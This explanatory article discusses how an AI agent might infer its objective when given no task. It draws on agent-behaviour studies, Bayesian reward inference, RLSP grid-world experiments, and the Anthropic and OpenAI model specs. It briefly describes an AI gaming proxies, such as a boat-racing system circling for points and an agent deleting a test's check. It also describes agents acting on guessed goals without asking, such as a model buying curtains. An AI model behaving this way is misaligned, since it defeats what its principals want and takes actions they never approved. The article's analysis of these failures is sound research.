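# How an AI agent should work out its task when nobody has stated it

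## What it means for an agent to have no stated task

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in an environment over several steps, such as running commands, editing files or moving in a game. Its environment is everything it can observe or change, and its objective (or goal) is what its actions should bring about. Most agents get their objective as an instruction from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. Sometimes the instruction is missing or leaves the purpose open, and the agent has to infer an objective from whatever else it can observe. Machine-learning researchers study parts of this problem as reward learning. Lawyers and economists dealt with a version of it much earlier, in contracts that omit something important.

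Suppose several developers share a code repository. At two in the morning a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times, launches a coding agent there with an empty prompt. The agent finds a failing test, a half-finished database migration (scripts that move stored data into a new layout) and an old to-do file. It has at least four candidate objectives: fix the test, finish the migration, work through the to-do file, or do nothing. Doing nothing is a serious candidate because the scheduler entry may be left over from a job that somebody finished months ago. Some mistakes would also do more harm than others. A developer can undo a bad test fix in a minute, but finishing the migration by mistake may rewrite customer records.

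Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, faces a similar situation when a user starts a repeating loop without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* documentation, it then uses a built-in maintenance prompt. The agent first continues unfinished work from the conversation, then handles the current branch's pull request (review comments, failed automated checks, merge conflicts), and looks for bugs or simplifies code only when nothing else is pending. It starts no new initiatives outside that scope, and it takes irreversible steps such as pushing or deleting only to continue something the transcript already authorized. Under those rules, the half-finished migration counts as unfinished work only if it began in the same conversation, and the failing test counts only if it belongs to the current pull request. The agent in the repository has no built-in prompt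 that ranks its possible tasks in this way.

### Four situations

An agent may lack a stated task in four different ways, and each leaves it something different to work out.

In the repository case, the agent has no instruction at all, which is easy to confuse with being told that it has no task. Szeider (2025) tested the second case in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, giving six large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) a prompt that included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote code to simulate it and then looked for bugs in the code. In four runs the agent experimented on its own behaviour, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature.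 o3 and GPT-5 set themselves projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all of its runs.

The agents in Szeider's runs knew that nobody was waiting for a result, but the agent in the repository cannot assume this, because a developer may be expecting a working build at nine. The behaviour of Szeider's agents also depended heavily on which model was running, so an agent's inclination to start a project is poor evidence that any principal wants one.

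An agent can also have a standing role without a current task, like a night watchman on a quiet night. This happens often in OpenClaw, a harness (the software around a model that supplies its observations, memory and tools) for personal assistants. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation described a check that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. Under the default prompt, the agent was to consult a checklist, follow the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw skipped the run if the checklist file was empty, but if the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

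OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* guide explains that ordinary scheduled jobs had replaced the special mechanism by November, but that the developers still distinguished an empty checklist from a missing one. That seems right, because an empty checklist is probably deliberate, whereas a missing one may only mean that nobody has written it yet. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* page adds that when a job runs in its own fresh session, no one is present to clarify or approve, and the agent should return a fixed silent reply if nothing needs doing.

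A vague request at least gives the agent a topic. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine which actions the user intended. In its example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation, but it assumes that the user wants overdue tickets paid, and pays them. The paper distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of language, since a word or sentence can have several meanings wherever it occurs. Whether a request is underspecified also depends on the context. "Sort out the migration" is underspecified if the agent has only the repository to go on, but it would be clear if the agent could also read minutes in which the team decided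 to drop the migration.

Even a clear request usually leaves its purpose and limits unstated. If a developer writes "make the failing test pass", deleting the check inside the test would satisfy those words, but hardly any developer would accept it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this gap to the incomplete contracts that economists study. A complete contingent contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe or verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, because real applications involve too many possibilities for anyone to specify the right action and reward for each.

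Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things, it will ignore the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because courts and custom add implied terms to human contracts. These terms depend on the circumstances, so giving the robot a fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase, the worker should go straight through. The agent therefore needs some way of working out what the people around it would object to in the current situation, since a longer instruction would still leave other cases uncovered.

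### Winning a game and serving a principal

The question "what is the goal here?" can mean either what counts as winning in an environment that somebody built with a goal in it, or what a principal wants.

The first has an answer inside the environment. In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, nobody tells the agent the objective, but each level ends when the player reaches a win condition that the designers programmed. An agent that reaches it has found the game's entire goal.

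A repository has no win condition. The nearest thing is its test suite, which is a proxy objective, a written or measured stand-in for what people want. A reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, is also a proxy when a designer writes one to guide a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall what happened when OpenAI rewarded a learning system with the points in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could score highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race, although people had expected it to race. In a repository, a developer may have committed a failing test on purpose, to mark a feature that nobody has built yet. An agent that makes that test pass with a shortcut increases the number of passing tests but removes the marker without building the feature. A proxy is still informative, and inverse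 reward design infers the true objective by treating the proxy as evidence about it.

Current agents often act without an answer to the question about the principal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in simulated household, science and online shopping environments. They replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx", left everything else unchanged, and told five models that they could either act or ask the user a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shopping environment. In household scenes, it acted 99.7% of the time when the history suggested a concrete next operation, such as opening a cupboard after walking up to it with an object in hand, but only 28.9% of the time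 when a choice was still open.

In one recorded run, the last action had been to select grey on a page selling curtains. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote in one response that nobody had stated the user's goal, but it continued by "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)" and bought the curtains. The click probably carried some information about the task, because the task description was still there when the click was made. But the click is evidence about the user only if that earlier choice was correct, and the model had no way to check this and went ahead without asking.

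A half-finished migration is the same sort of cue, where a cue is anything the agent can observe that makes one possible objective more likely than another. The agent can easily tell which script in the folder comes next, but that doesn't establish that anyone still wants it to run.

### Why the surroundings cannot settle it alone

An agent cannot close this gap by collecting more facts, even if it can predict everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two hidden parts: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects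 the two, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the reward is.

The files left by the developer who stopped halfway through the migration fit three explanations. She may have wanted to finish it but run out of time, she may be sensible and have decided against it, or she may want the exact opposite of what her actions suggest and reliably do the wrong thing.

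Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function, which take hardly any more information to describe. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Unlike the one-line proof, this argument relies on a notion of a "reasonable" programming language in which to measure simplicity, so it is only semi-formal.

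Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. People still regularly infer each other's wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that they often agree about who is being irrational. They can do this because they share assumptions about how wishes lead to behaviour. An agent needs such assumptions too, and has to get them from somewhere other than the files.

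*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the usual assumption precise by treating what a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assuming that the person tends to choose well. If $r(c)$ is the reward that option $c$ leads to, the person picks $c$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$, where $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. The person chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero, which reveals nothing about the reward, and almost always picks the best option when $\beta$ is large. The same idea covers traces that people leave without meaning to communicate. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence about what the household likes, because somebody could have left them in a heap.

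The weak point is that the agent usually has to guess which options the person had. If an administrator had cut off the developer's database access that week, the developer could not have continued the migration, so her stopping would not be evidence of what she wanted.

### Bayes' rule, with the migration as an example

Once the agent has an assumption of this kind, it can turn cues into probabilities. The prior is the probability it gives to a candidate objective before taking a cue into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For an objective $G$ and a cue $e$,

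$$P(G \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(e \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, $P(G \mid e)$ is the posterior, and $P(e \mid G)$ is the likelihood, which is how probable the cue would be if $G$ were the true objective. The sum is over all the candidates.

Suppose the agent considers two possibilities, that the team wants the migration finished and that the team wants it left alone, and starts at 0.5 for each. It then sees that nobody has touched the scripts for six months. Say that a team which wanted the migration finished would neglect it for that long with probability 0.1, and a team which had given up on it with probability 0.6. The posterior for "finish it" is

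$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.14$$

The numbers are invented, but the 0.1 and the 0.6 are where the assumption enters. They describe how this team's wishes end up as files, and no file contains them. If the team were so overloaded that it neglected wanted and unwanted work equally, both likelihoods might be 0.5, and the posterior would stay at 0.5. For a perverse team of the kind in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the two likelihoods would be swapped, and the same six months of neglect would raise the posterior to 0.86.

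The agent does not always have to know which objective is the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and that this does no harm when all of them lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. For example, a short note on where the migration stops and which tables it has already changed would help the team whether it means to finish the migration or undo it, but the uncertainty starts to matter when the agent considers running the next script.

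The agent in the repository therefore has to make several decisions in order. It first settles whether there is a task, and for whom, because the later decisions are pointless if a forgotten scheduler entry started the agent. If there probably is a task, the agent weighs the evidence about what it is, from the files, any partial instructions, and what people have recently done and left undone. It then looks for a quick way to disprove its leading guess, such as reading the history of the failing test before editing any code. If the guess holds up, the agent either asks a principal or proceeds. At two in the morning, asking may mean leaving a message and stopping. If it proceeds, it has to allow for the guess still being wrong, for instance by working on a separate branch that a developer can discard in the morning.

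## Deciding whom the agent serves and whether there is a task at all

Before the agent in the repository opens a file, it can check whether it has a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's builders put ahead of any conversation. It can also check what launched it, which tools and permissions it has, and whether anyone answers a message. These cues mainly help it work out who the principal is and whether that principal wants anything done tonight. They are usually much less useful for working out what the task is.

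### Cues at launch

A system prompt is normally the most informative clue to whom the agent serves. Even one line, such as "You maintain the billing service", identifies the team and the kind of work it expects. But the line can make the role look narrower than the team intends. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic example in which the prompt covers customer service for one software product and a user asks a general coding question. Claude, Anthropic's model, can typically help, because the operator (Anthropic's term for whoever builds a product on its models) would probably want it to.

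A missing system prompt is harder to interpret. It suggests that a developer is calling the model directly, since most consumer products add a prompt. In the repository, though, a template may have failed to fill in, or whoever set up the job may have relied on a default. Someone may also have emptied the prompt to retire the job and forgotten to delete the schedule. The agent sees the same empty string in all three cases, although there is a task only in the first two.

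How the agent started is often better evidence. A person who has just typed a command almost certainly wants something, whereas a scheduler entry shows only that somebody wanted something when they wrote it. The agent can look up who created the entry, when they last edited it, and whether anyone merged the work of earlier runs. An entry that a current developer edited last week probably reflects a live task, while a two-year-old entry whose author has left is probably a leftover. The account that runs the job is less helpful, because teams often run their jobs from a shared service account. The agent may not even be able to tell how many people are involved. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, notes that a model called through the API (the interface for other programs) cannot know whether there is an end user separate from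 the developer (OpenAI, 2025).

Tools and permissions are easy to overrate. Bayes' rule has a form that makes this visible, in which the odds on a hypothesis are multiplied by a likelihood ratio. If $W$ is the hypothesis that the team wants the migration run tonight, and $e$ is the cue,

$$\frac{P(W \mid e)}{P(\neg W \mid e)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)} \times \frac{P(e \mid W)}{P(e \mid \neg W)}$$

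Say the agent starts with a 25% probability (odds of 1 to 3) that the team wants the migration run, then finds that it can write to the database. In a team that gives almost every job the same credentials, it might have that access with probability 0.99 if the team wants the migration and 0.9 if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.1, so the probability rises only to 27%. Lacking access would be much stronger evidence that the team doesn't want the migration, since the ratio would be 0.01 to 0.1 and the probability would fall to about 3%. In a team that grants each job only what it needs, the probability of having access when the migration isn't wanted might be 0.1 instead of 0.9, and finding the access would then raise the probability that it is wanted to 77%. So the agent needs to know how the team hands out permissions, which it can't learn from the permissions alone.

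Tools can also distract an agent that does have a task. An unsigned engineering page on sysdesign-wiki describes a set of tools from the hosting company Fly.io that includes commands to create, list and delete network policies. In the page's example, a user asks a model with these tools to reproduce a bug, and the model may wrongly decide that the bug involves network policies. This is a practitioner's illustration, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs.

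Whether anyone is present mostly affects what the agent can do about its uncertainty. A reply to a message may settle everything, but the agent can infer almost nothing from silence at two in the morning, because the developers are asleep whether or not they want the build fixed. It certainly can't treat that silence as permission.

An empty prompt, one failing test and nobody around also look a lot like an artificial evaluation, and a model might conclude that its actions have no consequences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rule against acting on that conclusion, from the 29 October 2026 version of the spec: the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if there are signs of a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects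 must count too. The rule makes sense for the repository because an agent that mistakes a real database for a fake one may destroy customer records, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes some time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

Anthropic and OpenAI both rank the people an agent works for. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators and the end users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, in which the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An agent that nobody has spoken to therefore still has principals. In the repository, the team that configured the job is the operator or developer, and there is no user.

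Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude that if there is no operator prompt, it should assume someone is probably reaching it through the API and act as a good general collaborator for that kind of person. This helps Claude judge how much technical knowledge and latitude to assume when the person asks for something, but it doesn't supply a task if no request follows.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards while respecting their right to make the decisions that are theirs. If a user asks an agent to make a failing test pass, deleting the check inside the test is too literal, and redesigning the whole module because the agent dislikes its structure is too liberal.

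In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the five. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which implies that a model without them has to rely on less clear signals.

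A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec limits how the model may use context, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German IT professionals. The model should weigh the usefulness of a piece of context against the risk that it is out of date or misread, rather than use it merely because it is available. It should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference. If a developer asked the agent to finish one migration last month, for example, that is no evidence that they want migrations finished in general. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

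OpenAI also warns against inferring too much about what people want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, and that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This rule seems to me the most relevant one in either document to an empty prompt.

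 The agent may be 90% sure that the team would approve of finishing the migration, but the team still hasn't approved it.

When a situation is unclear or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Cornelißen gives the Spec's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on one have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases, which is true of the invoice example. Changed bank details are such a familiar sign of fraud that almost any cautious rule would have the agent check, so the example gives little help with a harder case like a half-finished migration.

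Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. That difference matters less than usual when there are no instructions. OpenAI's ranking lets a developer work out in advance which of two conflicting instructions takes precedence, but an empty prompt contains almost nothing to rank. Anthropic describes the agent's likely audience and leaves the rest to the agent's judgment. Under both documents, the agent has to infer from context what its principals want, and that inference doesn't have the force of an instruction.

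The agent also can't substitute a broad goal, such as benefiting humanity, for the missing task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes that as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

These documents describe intended behaviour, and Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, its later GPT-5 models mostly scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

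### Why a file cannot assign a task

Suppose a to-do file contains the line "drop the old customer table". The line is evidence that somebody, at some time, wanted somebody to drop the table. It would be an instruction if a developer had typed it into the agent's prompt.

Anthropic and OpenAI both draw this line. Under Anthropic's constitution, documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them just because they are there, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to serve the user. OpenAI's 2025 Spec had six levels of authority, from highest to lowest: OpenAI's root rules, system messages, developer messages, user messages, overridable guidelines and "No Authority". Tool messages and quoted text were in the last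 level, and the model was to ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegated authority to them. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

The rule is partly for security. Many people can put text where an agent will read it, including outsiders who propose changes to a public repository, and any of them could command the agent if text alone could assign tasks. The rule would make sense even if everyone were honest, because a file, unlike a prompt, may be out of date or may not have been written for the agent. The author of the to-do file may have written the line for a colleague who knew that a backup had to come first, or may have changed their mind since.

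The same words can gain authority if a principal delegates it. If a developer writes "work through the to-do file", the file's entries become part of the task. A harness that pastes the file into a developer message as plain text also gives every line that authority, perhaps without anyone intending it, because the 2025 Spec treats plain unquoted text in a developer message as the developer's instruction.

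OpenAI's lowest level also includes the model's own earlier messages. This matters for agents that keep notes between runs. A note such as "next: run the remaining migration scripts" shows what the agent planned in an earlier run, and that plan may have been a guess. If the agent treated these notes as orders in each new run, a guess could become an established task without any person having agreed to it.

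An agent with an empty prompt may still have a task, even if only principals can assign tasks. Principals can want things without stating them, and launching an agent may be a way of leaving it to find out what needs doing. The to-do file can help the agent discover an unstated wish, but it doesn't expand what the agent is allowed to do. A line in the file might justify drafting a script that drops the table, for a developer to review, but the agent would need permission from someone entitled to give it before actually dropping the table.

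### What models do when nobody gives them a task

Szeider's experiments come closest to showing what an agent does without any cues. Six models received no external task. The agents had a memory that lasted across ten cycles and a tool for writing to a human operator, but they could not act on the outside world. After each cycle, the harness fed the agent's last response back to it and started it again. The 18 runs fell into three patterns.

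GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each kept to one pattern in all three runs, but the other three models varied. Claude Sonnet 4 experimented on itself in two runs and philosophized in one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse. Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each run, even though Szeider had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. With only three runs per model, the results are better evidence that models differ than of how any particular model consistently behaves.

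The models also differed in how often they contacted the operator. o3 and GPT-5, which always set themselves projects, sent an average of 0.7 and 2.3 messages per run, while Opus sent 7.7 and Sonnet 8.3. In this small sample, the models most prone to inventing work were among those that least often contacted the operator, who could have told them whether anyone wanted it.

The agents still had some instructions, however. "Do what you want" is one, and the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that sat idle would have been disobeying, so the experiment cannot show whether these models would do nothing if they were allowed to. The operator may also have influenced the results. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that the aim was to observe "what emerges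 when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) removed more of the framing. It had models continue openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single full stop. It used no system prompt or chat template, the formatting that separates a user's turns from the model's and casts the model as an assistant.

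Each family of models still favoured certain subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literary and narrative text (9.1%), DeepSeek's models produced religious content much more often than the others, and Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of the GPT-OSS text on programming and mathematics as advanced or expert level, while Llama and Qwen mostly produced basic or intermediate material. The preferences persisted when the researchers changed the openings, the method of grouping texts by meaning, or the model that labelled the topics.

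This design avoids telling the model to explore, but it is further from an agent's situation in other ways. The models were continuing text and had no tools, no files and no one to serve. A model that tends to write about dynamic programming after a full stop won't necessarily start a programming project in somebody's repository. Both studies also used models that have since been replaced, so the details may not apply to current agents. In both studies, models without a task did not behave neutrally, and how they behaved depended on the model.

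### When a habit passes for an inferred task

This is a problem for the agent in the repository because, by Bayes' rule, cues that are about equally likely under every candidate objective leave the posterior close to the prior. In a language model, much of that prior comes from training. The agent may then report that the team seems to want a refactoring, even though the repository contributed almost nothing to that conclusion and a different model would have reported something else.

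Microsoft (2026) gives a simple example of such a default. If a developer asks a model in an empty chat which web framework to use, the answer will probably be React, because React dominates the training data. That answer mostly reflects what other people have written. The company's blog suggests asking again in a workspace that already contains files for Svelte, a rival framework. Those files are evidence about this developer.

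An agent can check for this before acting by naming the cue that supports its guess and asking whether it would have proposed the same task without that cue. "The team wants this test fixed, because it passed until yesterday and a developer has since written that it blocks the release" depends on facts about the team, while "The team wants better documentation" could be said of nearly any repository. A developer can run a stronger check by giving the same files to several different models. If they all choose the same task, the files may be the reason, although models with similar training data could also share a habit. If each chooses its own kind of project, the files don't determine the task.

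### Doing nothing, reporting in, or starting work

If the cues at launch remain weak, the agent still needs a default. Doing nothing is the right choice if the scheduler entry is a leftover, and it never damages the database. But it can cause serious problems if a developer expects a working build at nine. Quietly exiting every night could also hide a fault for months, such as a template that fails to fill in the prompt.

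Starting self-chosen work could bring the largest benefit, because the agent might fix the build before anyone wakes up. It is also the option that the model's habits can influence most. Even harmless work takes a developer's time, since somebody has to review it and perhaps reconcile it with changes the team was already making.

Reporting in avoids most of these problems. The agent can write that the scheduler started it without instructions, that it found a failing test and an unfinished migration, and that it has changed nothing. A developer can read this in a minute and notice either a broken template or a forgotten job. The agent can make the report more useful with work that changes nothing, such as finding the commit after which the test began to fail. The main drawback is that a team will soon filter out the same message if it arrives every night, so the agent should report once and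 write again only when something has changed. If an owner has deliberately set up a regular check with nothing on its list, as OpenClaw allows, a silent reply is better than a report.

Reporting in is therefore the best default of the three for an agent that can learn little from how it was launched. Stronger cues can justify doing more. If the scheduler entry is called "nightly test fixes" and a current developer edited it last week, the agent has a principal and a probable task, so it can start investigating the failing test.

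## Reading the state of the surroundings as evidence of what people want

If the cues at launch suggest that the agent in the repository has a task, it can look next at the repository itself, which developers have been shaping for years. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that such surroundings carry information about what people want, because people have already acted on them. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. The robot can still work out that the vase matters to her, because she has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care about it.

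*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that the useful evidence comes from things that take effort. Most of the things Alice might want would give her no reason to step around a vase, so an intact vase rules many of them out. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so an agent can learn almost nothing about her from a dusty vase.

### An untrodden carpet

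Jeon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. Although the robot has never seen anyone in the room, the carpet's condition can be strong evidence that people have deliberately avoided walking on it.

Suppose ten people have passed since somebody laid the carpet. Each crosses it with probability 0.5 if they are indifferent to footprints and 0.05 if they mind them. Suppose also that every crossing leaves a mark and that people decide independently. Ten people who mind leave the carpet clean with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$, and ten indifferent people do so with probability $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. With even priors, Bayes' rule gives

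$$P(\text{they mind} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.95^{10}}{0.95^{10} + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.998$$

If nobody passed, the carpet would be clean either way, and the probability would stay at 0.5. If there is an even chance that the room was locked the whole time, the likelihoods become about 0.80 and 0.50, and the posterior is only 0.61. If the last nine people simply followed the first, there was one decision instead of ten, and the posterior is only 0.66. The robot often can't tell which of these histories it is looking at, because the carpet looks the same in each.

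### How the robot simulates the past

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot knows how its world works, meaning which states can follow from which actions, but it doesn't know Alice's reward function. The programmers give it a list of features $f(s)$, which are measurable properties of a state $s$ such as the number of broken vases. The reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, so learning what Alice wants means finding the weights $\theta$. The robot proceeds as follows:

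1. It assumes some weights $\theta$.
2. It works out how a roughly rational Alice with those weights would have acted for $T$ steps. As in the model of choice that Jeon and colleagues use, her probability $\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta)$ of taking action $a$ rises exponentially with its value. It is proportional to $\exp(Q_t(s,a;\theta))$, where $Q_t$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and carries on in the same way.
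3. It computes how probable the observed state $s_0$ would then be.
4. It adjusts $\theta$ to make $s_0$ more probable, and repeats the process until the weights settle.

The third step is a sum over every past that could have ended in the observed state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

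Each term is the probability of one possible past $\tau$, a series of states and actions. It is the product of the probability of the starting state $s_{-T}$ and, for every step, the probability that Alice took the action $a_t$ and the probability $\mathcal{T}$ that this action led to the next state. In the carpet example, the carpet ends up clean only if all ten people walk around it, so the sum has a single term, $0.95^{10}$ or $0.5^{10}$.

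The fourth step uses the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

For each possible past $\tau$, the robot calculates how to change the weights to make that past more probable. It then averages these changes, giving more influence to pasts that better fit the present state. This is like inferring a reward from observed actions, except that the robot has to imagine the actions. Shah and colleagues avoid listing every past by computing the sums one time step at a time, but the method still has to go through every state, which limits it to very small worlds.

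The second step contains the assumption about behaviour that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, no observer can do without.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves from square to square. In most of them, the reward that Alice specified left out something she cared about. The robot added the inferred reward to the specified one and acted on the total. They compared RLSP with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, penalizing any change to the features, and relative reachability, which penalizes the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

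| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
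| Batteries, incomplete reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that penalized any change broke the train immediately, because breaking it kept its position the same. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants.

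The apple test comes closest to the situation of an agent without a stated task, because the specified reward was zero. Alice started with an empty basket, which held two apples by the time the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that apples in the basket were good, and the robot went on harvesting. The researchers had made this inference easier by including the number of apples in the basket among the features. A reward that is a weighted sum of such counts can express "more apples are better" but not "two are enough for a pie". Similarly, an agent that finds two fixed tests in a repository can't easily tell whether anyone wants a third.

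In the battery tests, the train needs a fresh battery to keep running. The robot found the train running and one of two batteries gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she wanted fewer batteries, because either preference would explain what the robot found. The mistake was harmless because both preferences lead to putting the other battery in the train, but it would matter if the robot could also throw batteries away. Similarly, if a developer has disabled a slow automated check to get a release out, the state of the repository could mean that the team wanted the release or that it dislikes the check.

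RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She had never had a reason to go near the vase, so finding it intact was hardly evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting position and had RLSP treat every position as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. It did so partly because it considered routes Alice had not actually taken, including some where the vase would have been in her way.

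### Simulating the past with neural networks

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to worlds too large for the full sum. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to predict which action probably came just before the observed state and which state came before that. It uses these predictions to simulate some possible pasts, then simulates forwards from where they began, using its current estimate of the reward. If the vase is intact in the backward simulations but broken in the forward ones, the algorithm raises the value of intact vases. It stops changing the reward when the two sets of simulations match.

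Deep RLSP can also learn its own features, but it needs separate data about how the world behaves. A single state isn't enough, because a reward that values only that state would fit it perfectly.

With the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP in the grid worlds. Lindner and colleagues then tried it on bodies in a physics simulator. From one state of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The state included the speed of each joint, so it held more information than a photograph would. Jumping was harder to learn, and Deep RLSP produced erratic hops from one mid-air state and came close to the original jump only when it had 50 states.

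Reconstructing the past, as Deep RLSP does, did not always improve the results. When the cheetah's task was to run forward, Deep RLSP scored an average of 4,591 from a single state, while a much simpler method, which just rewarded the cheetah for resembling the observed state, scored 6,466. A system trained on the true reward scored 13,236. For running backward, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP 5,730. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, but a single state is apparently enough to specify running quite well. The simpler method failed completely at balancing, though.

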